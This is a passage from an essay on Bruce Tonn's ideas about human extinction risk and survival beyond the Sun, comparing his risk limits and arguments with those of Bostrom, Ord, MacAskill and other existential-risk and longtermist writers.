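A yearly risk that hardly matters over 1,000 years can make survival over a billion years almost impossible. For a 99 percent chance of survival, the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years must be about 0.01, so a goal ten times more distant requires a yearly risk ten times lower. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for such distant goals. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, it implies a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years.

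The risk need not be tiny at the start if it falls quickly enough. Suppose it begins at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every century. The risk is then about 1 percent over the first century, half a percent over the next, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 2 percent. Humanity would have a 98 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would almost certainly die out within 100,000 years.

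Natural dangers set a minimum risk of extinction, though, unless people learn to remove them. Adrian Kent's paper on the safety of particle colliders cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits Earth with a probability of 10⁻⁸ a year (Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). That means about ten such impacts in a billion years. If each had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, impacts alone would reduce humanity's chance of lasting that long to 37 percent.

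Leaving early would raise the yearly risk that Earth-life could tolerate. If it reached another star within 500,000 years, it could face a yearly risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and still have a 99 percent chance of getting that far. This limit is 2,000 times higher than the one for a billion years.

All this assumes that the yearly risk of extinction is known. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 billion. The average is about one in two million, and if that were the actual risk, humanity would almost certainly not last a billion years. But its chance of lasting that long is almost 50 percent, because it would very probably do so if the lower risk is the true one. A high average estimate of the risk is therefore no reason to give up on a distant goal.

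### The limit of 2009

Tonn derived his 2009 limits on extinction risk, all at or below 10⁻²⁰, from three obligations to future generations, which he called the fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options criteria. The unfinished business criterion resembles Bennett's argument about business left undone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a full scientific theory of the universe as an example of such business.

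A yearly risk of 10⁻²⁰ would be a billion times stricter than the 10⁻¹¹ in the table. If 10⁻²⁰ is instead the risk over 1,000 years, the planning horizon Tonn often uses, it would be a trillion times stricter. Either way, the wish to outlast the Sun is not enough to justify the figure.

Kent shows how someone might arrive at limits of this size. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to an event that would kill six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then includes future lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, ten million times the number alive at once. Counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

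Kent admits that this counts the harm from a risk but not the benefits of taking it, and that such strict limits might be impossible to apply consistently. His figures also suit a particle collider better than humanity's total risk, because a government can refuse to build a collider but cannot opt out of the risk from asteroids. Even if only one in a million impacts by 10-kilometre asteroids killed everyone, the yearly risk would be 10⁻¹⁴, a million times higher than 10⁻²⁰. Astronomers may be able to rule out impacts from the asteroids they have found, but they can hardly be that certain about every comet as well. So the world very probably fails Tonn's standard, whatever *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* concludes.

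No society could verify that it met the standard. If something has not happened in *N* years, statisticians can usually say with 95 percent confidence that its yearly probability is below about 3 divided by *N*. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which puts the upper limit on the yearly probability of extinction at 1 in 100,000. Even that limit is doubtful, because nobody would be here to record an extinction. Establishing a limit of 10⁻²⁰ this way would take some 20 billion times the present age of the universe.

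The alternative is to rely on theory, and the collider case suggests how tightly theory can limit estimates of a risk. Physicists had a precisely defined danger to study, a hypothetical particle that might convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived similar natural collisions for 4.5 billion years. Even so, their upper limits on the risk from ten years of experiments ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, depending on their assumptions. The true risk may well have been zero. But to lower the limit to 10⁻²⁰, the physicists would have had to be almost perfectly sure of their assumptions, and scientists make mistakes in calculations far more often than once in 10²⁰ attempts.

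Tonn partly recognised the problem in later work with Dorian Stiefel. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no existing estimate of extinction risk used a rigorous method suited to the task. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) replaced single figures with upper and lower probabilities over 1,000 years. They linked these to six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which whole economies are organised around reducing the risk. This graded approach is more useful than a single limit of 10⁻²⁰. Any honest upper probability will exceed that limit, so a government that acted whenever the risk might be above it would never stop acting. The government needs to know how far the risk exceeds the limit and which measures would lower it most.

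### Speaking of descendants

By 2025 Tonn no longer based the case for human survival on outlasting the Sun. Tonn and Tonn, writing for doctors in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, directly state an obligation to prevent human extinction. They add obligations to bequeath sustainable societies and systems of production, to protect "the essential nature of what it means to be human", and to maintain options for future generations to explore their own paths. The list comes from Tonn's 2021 book *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction*, and the article does not mention Earth-life.

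The obligation to protect human nature is a marked change from 2007, when Tonn used "Homo sapiens" broadly enough to include any successor species. If humans matter only because they are clever enough to rescue Earth-life, their essential nature is worth protecting only if it helps with the rescue. By 2025 Tonn seems to value humanity for its own sake. This answers the objection about a more capable successor, but he still has to say which human traits are essential.

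Tonn and Tonn advise doctors, as they do futurists, to talk about descendants. A doctor's duty to do no harm, "one patient at a time", could extend to the patient's children, grandchildren and later descendants, and doctors might raise the subject respectfully when the moment is right. They admit that this needs much more thought. A patient who has just received a diagnosis may not want to discuss the fate of humanity, and one who cannot have children may find the subject painful.

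The appeal to family also justifies a weaker safety standard than Tonn's older goal. For a 99 percent chance that humanity will last another century, long enough for most grandchildren to live out their lives, the yearly risk of extinction must be no more than 1 in 10,000. That is ten million times higher than the risk that would give the same chance over a billion years. Love of one's grandchildren is a good reason to worry about war, pandemics and climate change, but it is compatible with accepting risks that make outlasting the Sun practically impossible.

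## How far Tonn anticipated existential-risk research and longtermism

By 2025, a research field had grown up around existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many researchers in the field also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

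"Transcending Oblivion" appeared three years before Bostrom's paper, but the earlier date alone doesn't establish Tonn as a founder. That also depends on whether he said the same thing as Bostrom and whether his work influenced anyone.

### Was Tonn first?

Others had argued before Tonn that extinction would be far worse than other disasters. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war could bring a "second death", which would destroy all future generations as well as the people alive. A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

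Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99 percent of people, and that the difference between those two outcomes is greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying. In 1991 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng called for extreme caution about anything that might destroy humanity, because extinction would end all future generations. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the dangers in *The End of the World* (1996) and defended a duty to keep the human race going. He estimated about a 30 percent chance of extinction within five centuries, the same horizon as Tonn's early planning.

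The goal of escaping the dying Sun was older still. Before the First World War the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested that humans would probably migrate from sun to sun as each one went out. Novelists had also imagined people staying on Earth after the Sun died, as in William Hope Hodgson's *The Night Land* (1912), where they live in huge pyramids warmed by heat from underground.

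Tonn has a better claim to priority on a narrower point. In 1999 he worried that people might go on living on Earth but lose the ability to leave the solar system. Beard and Torres credit Bostrom with extending the subject from extinction, on which Parfit and Sagan had concentrated, to disasters that humanity survives but that permanently limit what it can become. Tonn had described one such disaster before Bostrom did, although the astronomer Fred Hoyle had made much the same point in 1964. Hoyle warned that once the coal, oil and rich ores were gone, no species could regain advanced technology, so each planet would get only one chance.

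Tonn's original contribution seems to be how he applied these ideas. He treated the death of the Sun as a practical test for environmental policy and proposed that governments measure progress towards surviving it. Schell and Parfit were mainly concerned with nuclear war, and Tsiolkovsky with rockets.

### Lost potential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that could cause human extinction or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". The wording is close to Tonn's "Earth-life", but Bostrom specified intelligent life, whereas Tonn valued intelligence mainly because it could save the rest of life. Bostrom would consider a future with flourishing forests but no intelligent beings a complete failure.

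Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humans survive but can never develop into something greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything worth valuing. The outcome Tonn feared, in which people live contentedly on an Earth they can never leave, is a crunch.

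Tonn's goal of transcending oblivion does not cover what Nick Bostrom later called "shrieks" and "whimpers", in which humanity survives but its future goes badly. A cruel dictatorship that settled a dozen star systems would meet the goal as fully as a free society would. Tonn would no doubt object to the dictatorship, but he would have to appeal to some other principle.

Tonn and Bostrom also disagree about what counts as success. For Tonn, one new home outside the solar system was enough. In 2007 he called reaching it a "major step toward immortality", because settlers who had escaped one dying star could presumably escape others. If they did so but never occupied more than one planet at a time, Earth-life would have succeeded by Tonn's standard, but Bostrom would probably consider it an existential disaster, because humanity would have left unused almost all of the about 10¹³ stars in the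 cluster of galaxies around our own.

### Why waiting costs so much, and why it can still be right

In 2002 the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković estimated that every century of delay in settling space loses 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes. Tonn saw no urgency. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about stars and spacecraft. Tonn's goal is to meet a deadline, so delay loses nothing as long as the deadline is met, whereas Ćirković was adding up lives, and any delay reduces the total.

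Bostrom made a similar calculation in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars of our galactic supercluster could support 10²³ biological human lives a century. If future people ran human minds on computers, and those minds mattered as much as ours, the figure would be 10³⁸. He argued that even a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety before speed.

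A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose civilisation could flourish for *T* years and that every year would be equally valuable. A delay of *t* years then loses a share *t*/*T* of the total. Reducing the probability of extinction by *d* saves a share *d* of the expected total, so waiting is worthwhile whenever *t* is less than *d* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, which is roughly the trade-off Bostrom gave. A century's delay would lose only one ten-millionth of the total, so on these assumptions the number of lives at stake in extinction is 10 million times Ćirković's already enormous number.

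Baum, who also puts safety first, adds that survival gives people time to work out what to do in space. He is more cautious than Bostrom, saying only that the value of avoiding destruction "may be even larger" than that of settling space sooner, depending on details nobody has yet resolved.

This caution is sensible. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, compare five priorities, including preventing extinction, preventing a permanent collapse and speeding up space settlement. They complain that earlier writers chose between these priorities without much empirical study of how civilisation might develop. Speeding up settlement could be the right choice if people could establish settlements before a catastrophe struck. A settlement that could survive without Earth would make extinction less likely, which would partly resolve the conflict between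 speed and safety.

Later longtermists are closer to Tonn about delay than Ćirković is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "long reflection" on what to do with its future. He calculated that each year of waiting shrinks the reachable part of the universe by only about one part in five billion. At that rate, a delay of 10 million years would shrink it by about 0.2 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity should keep its options open and avoid locking in bad values.

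| Author | What matters most | Main kind of reason | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonn | Survival of Earth-life | Obligation | None, if Earth-life can still leave in time |
| Ćirković | Number of human lives | Size of the loss | 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes a century |
| Bostrom (2003) | Total wellbeing | Expected value | Huge, but small beside the loss from extinction |
| Ord | Humanity's long-term potential | Expected value and duties, including to past people | Very small |
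| MacAskill | Wellbeing of future people | Mostly expected value | Small beside extinction or lasting bad values |

Expected value here means the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Tonn also compared probabilities, as in his 2007 choice between humans and a successor species, but he never multiplied them by a number of future lives. He therefore avoids a difficulty for Ćirković and Bostrom, whose totals matter little to anyone who thinks that it is good to make existing people happy but that there is no reason to create happy people. The obligation to Earth-life that Tonn proposes doesn't depend on that question, although he has to explain why people owe anything to Earth-life as a whole.

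The agreement about safety also may not hold in every case. If humanity could leave now with a 99 percent chance of success, or wait 100 million years and leave with a 99.9 percent chance, Tonn's goal would favour waiting. The billion-year calculation would favour leaving now, because waiting would gain less than one percent of the total and lose ten percent. Nobody faces such a choice today, and most of the practical advice is the same for now.

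### Sustainability and the singularity

Tonn and Bostrom both used the distant future to criticise ordinary ideas of sustainability. In 2007 Tonn argued that sustainability should mean keeping Earth-life going until it has settled beyond Earth. Besides lower consumption, he wanted more work on fusion energy, space exploration and defence against asteroids. He thought short-sighted governments neglect such work because success is far off.

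Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk*, which compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air that is burning fuel unsustainably fast. Slowing the burn until the rocket hovers would make the fuel last a little longer, but the rocket might do better to burn faster and escape the Earth's gravity. On this view, the whole course of development has to be sustainable, but a temporary stage of it need not be. Tonn could accept the comparison, since he too treated life on Earth as a stage, but he would ask how much fuel is left. If the rocket would run out before escaping, hovering would at least allow time to find another source of power.

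MacAskill shares this worry. He argued that burning the most accessible coal could make it harder for the survivors of a collapse to industrialise again. Hoyle's 1964 warning was more absolute. Tonn's 2007 warning is somewhere between the two, since he wrote that depletion "may make it impossible" to maintain a higher level of technology.

In 2007 Tonn claimed that civilisation would have to pass through "the mythic 'singularity'" to survive. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word in 1993 for a future dominated by superintelligent computers. Other writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used it for technological change so fast that people today cannot imagine its results. Tonn's singularity, by contrast, would come partly from technology but mostly from "momentous changes in the way we think and behave". People would cooperate more and consume less, and their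 sense of belonging to all Earth-life would override national and religious loyalties. Reaching another star would show that humanity had come through the change.

Kurzweil expected technology to bring about his singularity within decades, whereas Tonn's could take thousands of years and depends on people deciding to live differently. Tonn's use of the word "singularity" therefore doesn't make him an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Although he cited Vinge, his 2007 list of threats includes nuclear war, asteroids, self-copying nanomachines, physics experiments and mass suicide, but not superintelligent computers. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might wipe out humanity.

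Tonn was also ahead of much of the field in his 2007 view that extinction would probably take a sequence of events. According to Beard and Torres, early researchers tended to study each danger separately and to trace a simple path from its cause to the final disaster. More recently, researchers from environmental science and disaster studies have looked at how failures in several global systems could combine. Tonn's view belongs with this later work, as does his interest in governments and ecosystems.

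Tonn also avoids part of a well-known criticism of the field. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that its dominant approach rests on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.) Tonn did not add up wellbeing, and he expected transhumans to emerge but did not treat creating them as the purpose of survival. He also wanted a worldwide online discussion in which tens of millions of people could take part. But his belief in a duty to make Earth-life outlast the Sun is hardly common either, and he proposed replacing national governments that failed to serve that duty.

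### Two versions of unfinished business

Tonn's 2009 limits on extinction risk rested partly on an "unfinished business" criterion. In 2023 the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen published a paper titled *Unfinished Business*. Its first footnote lists Tonn's 2009 article among eight works with remarks that suggest the idea, and Knutzen adds that nobody had yet developed it in detail. The oldest of these works, by Jonathan Bennett and Gregory Kavka, date from 1978, so Tonn did not originate the idea.

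Knutzen argues that extinction would be bad because it would end humanity's cultural development, a reason that doesn't depend on the happiness of people who might never exist. Human ancestors took about a million years to get from one type of stone tool to the next, whereas quantum mechanics is about a century old and scientists sequenced the human genome roughly 20 years ago. Humanity seems to be near the start of its cultural development.

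Knutzen thinks that not every worthwhile task gives people a reason to continue the species. Feeding the hungry is urgent, but it is only a reason to help people if they exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue. Tonn's goal of moving Earth-life to another star is harder to count as unfinished business, because it is a way of preserving life and Knutzen values development over mere preservation. The science and art that people produced on the way would qualify more easily than the arrival of the bacteria.

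Tonn also used the idea to support a limit on extinction risk, whereas Knutzen uses it to explain what makes extinction bad and sets no limit. Unfinished business alone seems unlikely to justify a limit as low as 10⁻²⁰. If humanity needed a million years to complete its most important projects, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million would give it a 99 percent chance of surviving that long.

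Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, use the name for another view. They think that when people make great sacrifices so that others can achieve something, the others wrong them by failing to achieve it. On this view, humanity owes it partly to the dead to survive. Ord has a similar thought, but Knutzen is sceptical of such debts and leaves them out of his account.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, questions Knutzen's suggestion that further cultural progress would make human history more "collectively meaningful". Masny argues that if a meaningful history resembles a meaningful life, it gives substantially different reasons for preventing extinction from those Knutzen proposes. A scientist who dies at 60, for instance, may leave important work undone and still have had a very meaningful life, and it is not obvious that another 20 years in the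 laboratory would have made it much more meaningful.

### Who read Tonn?

Futurists noticed the 1999 essay early. Invitation to ETI, a project the futures researcher Allen Tough founded to make contact with extraterrestrial intelligence, described the essay on its website and called it "recent". This shows that Tonn had readers in his own field, but it is little evidence of whether the philosophers and scientists who later studied existential risk read him.

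The best evidence that later researchers knew Tonn's early work comes from Baum. In 2016 he listed Tonn's 1999 and 2002 papers among earlier discussions of the vast opportunities in space, alongside work by Ng, Ćirković and Bostrom. He cited both again on the need to prevent civilisation's collapse before pursuing them. Baum and Owe cited the 2002 paper again in 2022. So at least one prominent researcher in the field knew Tonn's early work and thought it relevant. It is harder to tell whether it changed his mind, because he could have found the same priority in Ng or Bostrom.

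The 2019 paper on long-term trajectories, which Baum led, gives Tonn a smaller role. Baum and colleagues refer readers to Tonn's 2018 article for a discussion of ethics. When they list people who had argued for putting the prevention of extinction first, they name Sagan, Parfit, Ng and Jason Matheny, whose 2007 paper weighed the cost of preventing extinction against the future lives it would save. Two of Baum's co-authors, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded, so by then some of Bostrom's colleagues had at least put their names to a paper that cited Tonn.

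Beard and Torres name Parfit and Sagan as forerunners of Bostrom's idea, but cite Tonn for his 2013 paper with Stiefel on methods of estimating existential risks. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* covers a much longer period, in which Tonn's 1999 essay comes very late. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* describes the book as an account of how people gradually realised that humanity's potential is enormous and fragile.

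None of this shows that Tonn influenced Bostrom, Matheny, Ord or MacAskill. The arguments they share with him were available from Parfit, Leslie and others, so the similarity is weak evidence that they learned from him. A missing citation would not rule out influence, since authors do not cite everything they read and may pick up an idea from a colleague without knowing where it came from.

The influence of existential-risk research on Tonn is easier to document. In 2007 he cited Leslie's book and the astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour*, but not Bostrom. In his 2018 article he cited three works by Bostrom, including the 2002 paper, as well as Parfit, Matheny and Baum. In 2009 he was writing about "risks of human extinction", but by 2013 he and Stiefel were using Bostrom's term "existential risks" in a title. In the 2018 article he listed their 2014 paper as "Existential risk and uncertainty",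 although they had published it as "Human extinction risk and uncertainty".
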